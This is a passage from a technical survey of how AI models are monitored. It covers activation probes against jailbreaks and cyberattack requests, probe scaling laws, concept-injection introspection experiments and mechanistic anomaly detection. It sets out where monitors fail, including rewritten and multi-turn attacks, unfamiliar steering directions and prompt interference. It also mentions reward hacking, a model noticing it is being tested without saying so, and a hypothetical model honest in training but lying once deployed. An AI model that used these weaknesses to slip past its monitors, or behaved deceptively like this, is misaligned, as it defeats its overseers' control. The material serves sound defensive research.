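Suppose a probe with weights w = (1, −1, 2) and bias b = −2 is applied to the activation h = (2, −1, 0.5). Then z = w·h + b = 2 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 2, and the predicted probability that the example is harmful is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) ≈ 0.88. The training penalty is −log p = 0.13 if the example is harmful and −log(1 − p) = 2.13 if it is harmless. Each training step shifts w by a small multiple of (y − p)h, where y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, so a confident mistake changes the weights much more than a correct answer does. For a layer with 4,096 entries, the finished probe consists of 4,097 numbers, which are the 4,096 weights and the bias.

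Labels usually apply to a whole conversation, while the probe scores single tokens. If two conversations begin with the same chemistry question and only one later turns to nerve agents, the same opening is labelled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training therefore pushes the probability of harm that the probe assigns to the opening towards 0.5, even though the question is harmless.

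Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They average the logits over the short sliding window mentioned earlier, which is 16 tokens long in training. They then weight the penalty at each position t by how harmful the averaged logit z̄ makes it look:

weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ) / (sum of exp(z̄) over all positions)

If three positions have averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3, the last gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe is therefore barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless, even when the conversation becomes harmful later. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on whichever position came closest to a false alarm, which suits a system where one alarm stops the whole answer. Combining averaging and weighting worked better than using either alone. At runtime, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with a running average because it requires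 storing only one number between tokens.

Probes take very little computation to run. A probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) found that probes could match medium-sized language models at spotting conversations that could lead to serious harm, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

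### A probe and a classifier together

Cunningham and colleagues built their probe for Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The system aims to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates synthetic training conversations from a set of written rules, called a constitution. The training set can therefore include threats that nobody has tried yet, as long as someone has written a rule about them.

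The probe was tested on about 7,000 attempts by red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, whose conversations were not used in training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer, and more succeeded when the probe read fewer layers. The probe nearly matched a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, and beat a fine-tuned model a third of that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions than either model did.

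Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining the two language models. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe and the classifier making different mistakes. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two language models' scores did with each other, even though all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data.

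In the matched-filter model, adding a second detector helps more when the noise in the two detectors' scores is less correlated. Suppose two detectors each have δ = 3, which gives 46% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9, averaging the scores raises δ only to 3.08 and recall to 50%. With a correlation of 0.3, δ rises to 3.72 and recall to 74%. Adding an activation detector to a text detector can therefore improve recall more than adding another text detector, even if the activation detector is no more accurate by itself.

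In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores everything and sends suspicious conversations to the Haiku classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Over a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three that had no probe. They measure robustness by the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries. A serious vulnerability is an attack that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

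| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

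The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. The last system faced about 198,000 queries, which would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average at the first system's rate. Even at that rate, chance would have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The probe did not reduce refusals, since the two systems above it in the table refused slightly less traffic.

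Red-teamers spent roughly 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and none found a single attack that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the third system either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no such attack therefore indicates how hard a system is to break, but can't establish that nobody will break it.

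### When prompts get longer

Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained them on short prompts, with the attacks under 10,000 tokens, and tested them on prompts of about 900,000 tokens. In these long prompts, a short request appeared before, after or among whole repositories of code. Most of the standard designs failed, each in a way that depended on how it combined token scores.

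Averaging over all tokens dilutes a harmful request far more as the prompt grows. A 200-token request makes up 10% of a 2,000-token prompt but only 0.02% of a 900,000-token one. An attention probe reduces this dilution by learning which tokens to weight more heavily, but a long enough prompt still dilutes the request. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request accounts for 94% of the total weight in the short prompt and 3% in the long one. Taking the highest running average avoids dilution, but a long harmless prompt then has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a high score by accident.

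Kramár and colleagues compute an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keep the highest average. This limits the dilution of a signal to ten tokens, and a single odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
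| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it took 22 times the computing resources because the activations for so much text no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the best are kept, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The search independently produced designs that take maxima, and its best design performed about as well as the one they chose. The choice of design mattered far more than the random starting point for training. Picking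 the best of 100 starting points reduced their overall error measure by 0.008 on average, while switching from the averaging probe to the best design reduced it by 0.039.

The last two columns of the table cover problems that remained. In a multi-turn attack, the conversation starts out harmless and escalates over several messages. In a rewritten attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro has embedded a harmful request in a story or scenario. The chosen probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and two-fifths of the rewritten ones. The running-average probe caught nearly all the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it had mostly learned to react to the subject. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

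The chosen probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, about 14 times the rate at which Anthropic's complete system refuses traffic. That rate is too high for refusing requests based on the probe alone, but the probe works well as the first stage of the two-threshold system described earlier, which can outperform Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

### How many labels, and how large a model

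A probe works only on the model it was trained for, because another model's activations have different directions. Each new model therefore needs a new probe, and until recently nobody could predict how good it would be. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) set out to do so from the model's size and the number of training labels. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels, on six tasks that included spotting false statements, harmful requests and prompt injections.

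Many public datasets were too easy for this purpose because a probe could often classify the examples from a few words. Wu and Wei therefore built pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, a request for a printer that produces passable "twenty pound notes" is labeled harmful, while the same request for "stage money" is labeled harmless.

They measured error as E = 1 − AUROC. For the Qwen2.5 family, on the task of spotting false statements, a probe of Cunningham and colleagues' design with plenty of labels followed a power law in the number of parameters N, counted in billions:

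E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Doubling the size of the model cuts the error by about 14%. With n labels, the error starts at 0.5, which is guessing, and falls towards that floor:

E(N, n) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + n√N)

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with 100,000, after which more labels barely help. Larger models have a lower floor and approach it with fewer labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor, and the largest needed 240.

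The same two laws fitted the other families and tasks, with different constants. When fitted on a family's smaller models, they predicted the error of the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. They also help in choosing a design. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the laws predicted that a simple probe on the last token would do better than the all-layer probe with fewer than 9,300 labels, and worse with more. The measured crossover was at 9,100.

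These results are encouraging because they suggest that monitoring gets easier as models grow. But the error floor is high for detecting false statements, which is a hard task. With 72 billion parameters and a million labels, the AUROC was 0.944. If the scores were Gaussian, δ would be about 2.2, and a threshold allowing 0.1% false alarms would catch only a fifth of the false statements. The test examples also came from the same sources as the training examples, so the laws predict how well a probe will detect threats like those it was trained on.

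### Watching the model as well as the user

The systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly look for users with bad intentions. Developers can train a probe to detect the model's own misconduct in the same way, if they have examples of it. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and reports that its probes can detect it in real time.

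Reading activations may soon matter more for this purpose than it does for misuse. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which leaves less for a text monitor to find. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations is becoming more urgent.

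Natural language autoencoders are an alternative to linear probes for this purpose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The method needs no labeled threats, and investigators can read the descriptions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. Many monitoring techniques are still new, however, and according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), researchers do not yet understand well how effective they are or where they fail.

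### Threats outside the training data

The obvious objection is that a probe covers only what its training data resemble. The Gaussian model puts a number on this as well. Suppose a developer builds a matched filter for a direction u and the attacker adds v instead. The signal shrinks from δ to δ cos θ, where

cos θ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u × vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

If u and v are 60° apart by this measure, the filter keeps half its signal, which may still be enough, but at right angles it has no signal, however strong the steering. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. At that cosine, the filter would detect the attacker's vector only once δ reached about 190, while the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't require a known direction, would detect it at 16.5.

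How much this matters for text depends on what is new about the threat. A jailbreak often disguises a familiar request, and if the model can still answer the request, its activations probably still represent it. That would explain why Cunningham and colleagues' probe stopped nearly all the attempts by red-teamers whose attacks were not in its training data, since they were asking about weapons covered by the constitution. There is no similar reason to expect a probe trained on weapons to detect a fraud scheme, and neither company claims in its paper that it would.

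The Gemini results show that a detector can miss even a familiar request in an unfamiliar form. The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks as written and 70% of the same kind of attack after Kramár and colleagues had applied known jailbreaks to it. The chosen probe missed 9% and 2% respectively, so a better design can remove some of this weakness, although the chosen probe was still weak against rewritten attacks.

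Defenders can also widen the training data. A linear probe is small enough to retrain quickly on a newly discovered attack, and Wu and Wei's laws allow a rough estimate of how many examples that would take. Until someone discovers the attack, though, it gets through. Tampering is harder to detect because a probe trained only on text has had no examples of activations with a vector added. Defenders can address this by adding steered activations to the training set, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa did when they trained models themselves to detect steering. The set should include enough different vectors that the one an attacker chooses is close to one of them.

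## The case for having the model report interference

A separate program, such as a probe or a distance detector, has to learn what a model's activations normally look like, while the model already works with them. Its later layers also compute with any vector that someone adds, so if an operator asks, the model may be able to report that something has changed and even name the concept that the vector represents.

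The model may also have a better baseline for what is normal. A Mahalanobis detector compares an activation with the average over all normal text. Later layers of the model could, in principle, compare it with the activation this prompt should have produced. Normal activations vary much less for a given prompt than across all text, so the same added vector would stand out more clearly. Nobody designed language models to make this comparison, so only experiments can show whether they do.

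### Anthropic's concept-injection experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested nine Claude models. Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector for one of 50 words, starting just before the question and continuing through the answer.

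A response counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect an injected concept before mentioning that concept, and then named it correctly. The order matters because a model steered towards bread will soon start writing about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and added the vector about two-thirds of the way through the model. That 20% is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, with 50 trials each, so some of it may be luck. When Lindsey injected nothing, the production models made no false claims in 100 trials, but this is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3%, about 60 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Anthropic has since released several generations of models, so these figures may not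 describe current ones.

Lindsey checked two simpler explanations. The same vectors did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, which is evidence against injection making the model say yes to anything. Opus 4.1 also still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests it was not claiming detections just to have an excuse to talk about the concept.

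Results were much weaker in conditions closer to real tampering, where an attacker will not announce the injection and the vector need not stand for a word. When the prompt did not mention injection and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the vector. The model did not report random vectors, which stand for no particular concept, until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it reported only 9 of 100.

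Tampering can also change the report. In another experiment, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the word's vector to the activations before the answer, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it.

### Signals missing from the answer

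A model's answers may reveal less than its activations contain. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Vogel (2025) injected a vector for "cat" into the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered no, but the probability of "yes" as the next token rose from 0.15% to 0.52%, a change nobody would notice from reading the answers.

In *Latent Introspection*, a larger study of the same model, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the vector before asking the question. They steered the model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. The text therefore held no clue, and the vector was no longer acting when the model answered. Any evidence of the injection had to come from the results that a transformer stores from earlier tokens for attention to use later. An operator monitoring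 a model might well face the same situation, asking about tampering that happened earlier in the conversation.

The probability of "yes", averaged over nine concepts, was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer could draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

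They also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token probabilities as if it were the last layer. In injected runs, the "yes" signal appeared around layer 48 of 64, approached 100% near layer 60, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. An operator could read the signal at layer 60 and ignore the model's answer, but this would turn self-report into a kind of probe. The operator would also have to set the threshold carefully, because Vogel saw a weaker "yes" in the late layers even when nothing had been injected.

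One likely reason for the suppression is that training teaches models to deny having inner states. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found evidence for this in Gemma 3 27B. When they removed the direction in its activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Few operators would disable refusals to get a tampering alarm. A less drastic method was to train a single vector and add it permanently. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on 100 concepts not used to train it, with no false alarms.

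Training also seems to create the ability. Macar and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3.1 32B that its developers had published from successive stages of training. The early versions often reported an injection whether or not there was one. The model could reliably distinguish the two cases only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

The wording of the prompt has a large effect on accuracy. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts on the Qwen model, and accuracy ranged from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 84%. The best prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and included a long stretch of meaningless filler text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document that had helped Qwen reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. An operator would therefore have to find a suitable prompt for each model, much as a developer has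 to train a new probe for each one.

The stored results also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a shuffled list of nine concepts and read its choice at layer 62. It correctly identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". With the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept.

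### The bias towards yes

A model that answers yes more often after an injection has not necessarily detected it. Adding a vector disturbs the later layers, which may make the model more likely to answer yes to any question.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes". Without an injection the difference was −3.96, or a 2% chance of "yes" if those are the only two options. A strong injection at the first layer raised the difference by 3.19, and the chance of "yes" to 32%. Once they corrected for the model's initial preference for "no", this looked like detection with 97% accuracy. But the same injection raised the difference by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is plainly no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the detection question and on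 the factual questions had a correlation of 0.999.

Lindsey's control found no general bias toward yes in Claude, but it counted yes answers, and the blog post *Introspection or entropy?* points out that counting can miss a shift. If the logit gap between yes and no on one question rises from −10 to −7, the chance of yes goes from 0.005% to 0.09%, too small a change to see in 50 trials. On another question, an equal rise from −3 to 0 takes the chance from 5% to 50%. A model is probably surer that humans cannot breathe underwater than that nobody has injected a thought, so a general bias could change only its answer about injected thoughts.

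The post also describes a test on 14 open models that directly measured the gap between yes and no. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question no further towards yes than answers to unrelated factual questions. Results varied widely between models. Compared with the factual questions, the detection question moved 4.1 further towards yes in one small Qwen model and 2.8 less in a larger one. Injection mostly shrank the gap, moving confident noes towards yes and confident yeses towards no. This looks more like a loss of confidence than a preference for yes.

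In a further test, the prompt asked about one concept, such as oceans, while the researcher injected either that concept or a very different one. None of the 14 models said yes significantly more often when the two matched. The post concludes that injection first disrupts the model, which makes it say yes, and that the still-active vector then makes the concept's name the most likely next word. A reply beneath the post from the *Latent Introspection* team points out that this second step cannot explain their results, because they had switched the vector off before the model answered. Their own controls do not fully rule out the first step. Injection barely shifted the answers to clear factual questions, but it shifted the answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points.

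A model's report of an injection is useful even if the model can't identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can often detect an injection but not identify it, and tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A report that reflects only a general loss of confidence is a bigger problem for a monitor, because an odd prompt might cause the same loss.

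Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this with prompts telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary prompts, but often reported one on these. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama still chose injection disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original experiment may reflect a sensitivity to anything irregular. If so, self-report shares the weakness of the distance detectors, which raised false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text.

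### Asking where instead of whether

Hahami and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could locate an injected vector, a task where a bias towards answering yes doesn't help. They gave the model ten sentences, injected a vector into the activations for one of them, and asked which one it was. The same model had failed their yes-or-no test, but here it was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy.

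Both abilities depended on an early injection. The model located injections best at layer 2 of 32, and accuracy was no better than guessing from layer 11 on. The correct answer took 10 to 15 layers to form, while later layers gradually reduced the disturbance. Tampering late in the model would therefore leave too few layers for the answer to form. However, Lindsey got the best results from Claude with injections two-thirds of the way up, so the layers where reporting fails may differ between models and tasks.

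The prompt in the ten-sentence test also told the model that there was an injection, so the test could not measure false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added "none" as an eleventh option. Averaged over six ways of labelling the locations, Qwen3 4B located 54% of injections and raised a false alarm on 11% of untouched runs. The corresponding figures were 44% and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 66% and 12% for Gemma 3 12B. Llama's false-alarm rate was 87% with one set of labels and 3% with another.

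These figures overstate the ability, because Zou and colleagues chose the best layer and injection strength for each model and kept only the 300 concepts that it located most accurately. When they injected random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below chance. The ability is therefore real but far too unreliable to use as an alarm, at least in models of this size.

They also traced how the model produces its answer. A set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, 3% to 4% of the model's heads, influences whether the model reports a location. One or two heads in a later layer help determine which location it reports. When the researchers reset the 32 heads to their values from an untouched run, the model mostly answered "none", even though the later heads still carried the location.

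In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues found a similar two-stage process, but mainly in the feed-forward layers. Some features there push the answer towards "no" by default. Earlier features, each sensitive to particular kinds of disturbance, can together switch off these default-no features. Resetting the main default-no features to their undisturbed values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

They also found evidence against a simple yes bias in this larger model. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. If detection depended only on how far a vector pointed towards yes, at most one direction of each pair could trigger it, but both directions did in 23% of pairs.

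### Training a model to report steering

The models discussed so far were not trained to detect injections. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open models to do so using 500 concepts, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Training took about four hours per model on one GPU.

Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector, which the model had to name. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. An eighth contained a random vector and an eighth no vector at all, and for both of these the model had to answer that it detected no injection. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the model's other abilities. They then tested each model on 121 new concepts:

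| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

Detection also depended on strength. Gemma detected none of the vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

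None of the seven models raised a false alarm on clean prompts, but the test had only 125 clean trials, so it could have missed a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. In a separate test that varied which token received the vector, Gemma's false-alarm rate was 4% to 6%. When the researchers moved the injection point to a quarter of the way up the model, Gemma reported an injection on every trial, whether or not there was one.

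The model's reports depended strongly on the direction of the vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods and scaled them all to the same length. They then compared each with the vector built by the training method, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Some of the results were:

| Method of building the vector | Cosine with the training method's vector | Detected |
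|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Weights of a logistic-regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Weights of a ridge-regression probe | 0.70 | 64% |
| Direction of greatest variance | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

A general tampering detector would have caught the last two kinds of vector, since they disturb the activations just as much. The trained model behaves more like the matched filters described earlier, whose signal weakens as the angle between the added vector and the expected direction grows. It can detect concepts it wasn't trained on because their vectors are made the same way as the training vectors, and so probably lie in a similar region of activation space.

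The training examples encouraged this by rewarding the model for denying that a random vector was an injection. The researchers count its 94% denial rate as correct rejections, but a tampering alarm with that rate would miss 94% of the random vectors. Training on random vectors with the opposite label might produce a broader detector, although it would probably raise more false alarms.

In Gemma, training seems to have redirected a process that already existed. Different concept vectors point in different directions at layer 28, and later layers gradually rotate their effects towards one shared direction. The average cosine with this direction rises from about 0.2 to 0.75 by layer 41. When the researchers added the predicted result of this rotation at layer 41, the model was as likely to report an injection as in a fully steered run. Adding the original vector there did not have this effect.

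Text can still interfere with the report. When the surrounding text discussed one concept while the researchers injected another, Gemma's success rate fell to 70%. When it failed, it missed the injection rather than naming the wrong concept. An attacker who controls some of the prompt could therefore make this kind of alarm less reliable.

The training also damaged the models' other abilities, most severely in Gemma. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the added weights to 70% of their strength brought these scores back up to 67.0% and 66.5%, but detection fell from 95% to 77%. The Qwen models lost less. An external probe avoids this damage because it leaves the model unchanged.

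### Detecting steering without resisting it

A model that can tell it is being steered might be expected to correct for it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this by steering five of the models towards a specific wrong answer on 150 factual questions. These are the shares of trials in which the model gave that answer, averaged over six strengths:

| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
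|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Training made every model easier to steer, partly because strong steering often made the untrained models produce nonsense, which did not count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead.

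The detection training also made Qwen 2.5 32B less safe. Without steering, the model complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. With the strongest steering towards compliance, it complied with 19% before the training and 55% after it. Much of this difference was therefore present without steering, probably because further training of almost any kind can weaken a model's refusals. But steering also increased compliance more in the trained model, by 32 percentage points compared with 18 in the original.

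The researchers think the report and the behaviour depend on separate computations. The later layers turn the disturbance into a statement that something is wrong, but nothing uses that statement to cancel the vector's effect on the answer. They suggest that the model would need separate training to answer correctly despite an injection, and they don't know whether that training would interfere with detection.

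The model doesn't have to resist an injection for monitoring to work, because the operator can withhold the answer once the model reports one. But the operator has to ask the model first. These models learned to answer questions about injected thoughts, with the vector added at the last token of the prompt, and a user who wants a recipe won't ask such a question. The operator could save a copy of the conversation's stored results and ask the question there, as in *Latent Introspection*, without the user seeing it. Each check would take extra computation, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not test whether their trained models can detect a vector after someone has removed it.

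The operator also has to trust the answer. Lindsey warns that a model with better access to its own states could learn to report them selectively. It might also behave differently when researchers steer it, which they sometimes do in safety tests to stop a model from treating the test as a test. Training models to report tampering could make those tests less informative, since a model could behave well only because it has detected the steering.

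## The case for judging how an output was produced

A model can reach the same answer in different ways. Suppose someone asks a coding model whether a program is safe to run. It may answer yes because it has read the code and found nothing wrong, or because a comment in the code contains the trigger for a backdoor that makes it approve anything. The program may look ordinary even with the trigger in it. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to tell such cases apart by checking whether the model produced its answer by its usual process.

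Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed the idea at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) presents it as a possible way of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting a model to reveal the information it holds.

### The normal reason

ARC's example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. In the trusted set, the diamond always appears on camera because it is still in the vault. Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. A good enough model predicts the same picture as before, but only because the robber made the fake look like the diamond. A monitor that could compare this reason with the normal one would raise an alarm, even though nothing in the predicted picture is unusual.

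This test differs from measuring how far an activation lies from normal. It should pass an unfamiliar input that the model handles through its usual process, and it can flag a familiar-looking input that sets off an unusual one. ARC hopes the method would also catch a model that answers honestly in training only because it has concluded it must to survive, and then gives false answers once deployed. Both behaviours may use the same parts of the model, but in deployment the model's strategy also makes its answers vary, which it never did in training.

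ARC proposes first finding an explanation of why the model behaves as it does on the trusted set. The explanation may combine many reasons, and a few may be bad, since nobody can be sure that the trusted set contains no tampering. The developer therefore picks a small share of the trusted behaviour, ε, that is larger than the bad reasons could plausibly account for. For each new case, the monitor raises an alarm if dropping reasons that account for up to ε of the trusted behaviour could leave the case unexplained. Suppose three reasons account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the trusted behaviour, and ε is 1%. The monitor can drop only the third reason, so it flags only cases that depend on it.

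The test produces some false alarms. If a thousand harmless reasons each account for 0.1%, the monitor can drop any one of them, so it flags every case that depends on a single reason. ARC considers this manageable because a cleaner trusted set allows a smaller ε.

Good outcomes with unusual causes are a more serious problem. Suppose the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, and an AI system later stops a robber with a new defence. The diamond is safe, but for an abnormal reason, so the monitor may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, both sensors read normally for the same reason, which is that the diamond is safe. A robber would have to fool each sensor separately. ARC had not worked out whether its explanations could capture this difference.

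Nobody can yet run ARC's test on a language model. It requires a precise definition of an explanation and an automatic way to find one, and ARC had neither in 2022. Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and is still pursuing mechanistic explanations as a way to detect misalignment. *Returning to ARC* gives a less than even chance that explaining a model's behaviour is not much harder than training the model, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. Meanwhile, experimenters have looked for substitutes for an explanation that are easier to obtain.

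### Alice and Bob

The research group EleutherAI built a test in which the normal and abnormal processes are both known. It trained "quirky" models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 = 36. If the prompt says that 12 + 14 = 99, the model should answer "false" for both characters, but it uses a different process for each.

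Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fitted detectors to a trusted set of Alice cases from the easiest quarter of the questions and tested the detectors on Alice and Bob cases from the hardest quarter. A developer would face a similar gap, since people can check a model's work on easy problems but may need the monitor most on problems they can't check.

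The names in the prompts strongly affected the results. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and every abnormal one the word "Bob". EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that a detector could get a perfect score just by reacting to the name. The average AUROC of 0.95 on that version may therefore reflect little ability to detect a different process. Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set contained only four of the Alice-like names, and the test cases used 12 others of each kind, so an unfamiliar name no longer revealed which cases were abnormal. With this change, a Mahalanobis detector on the Mistral model did worse or no better on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many of them.

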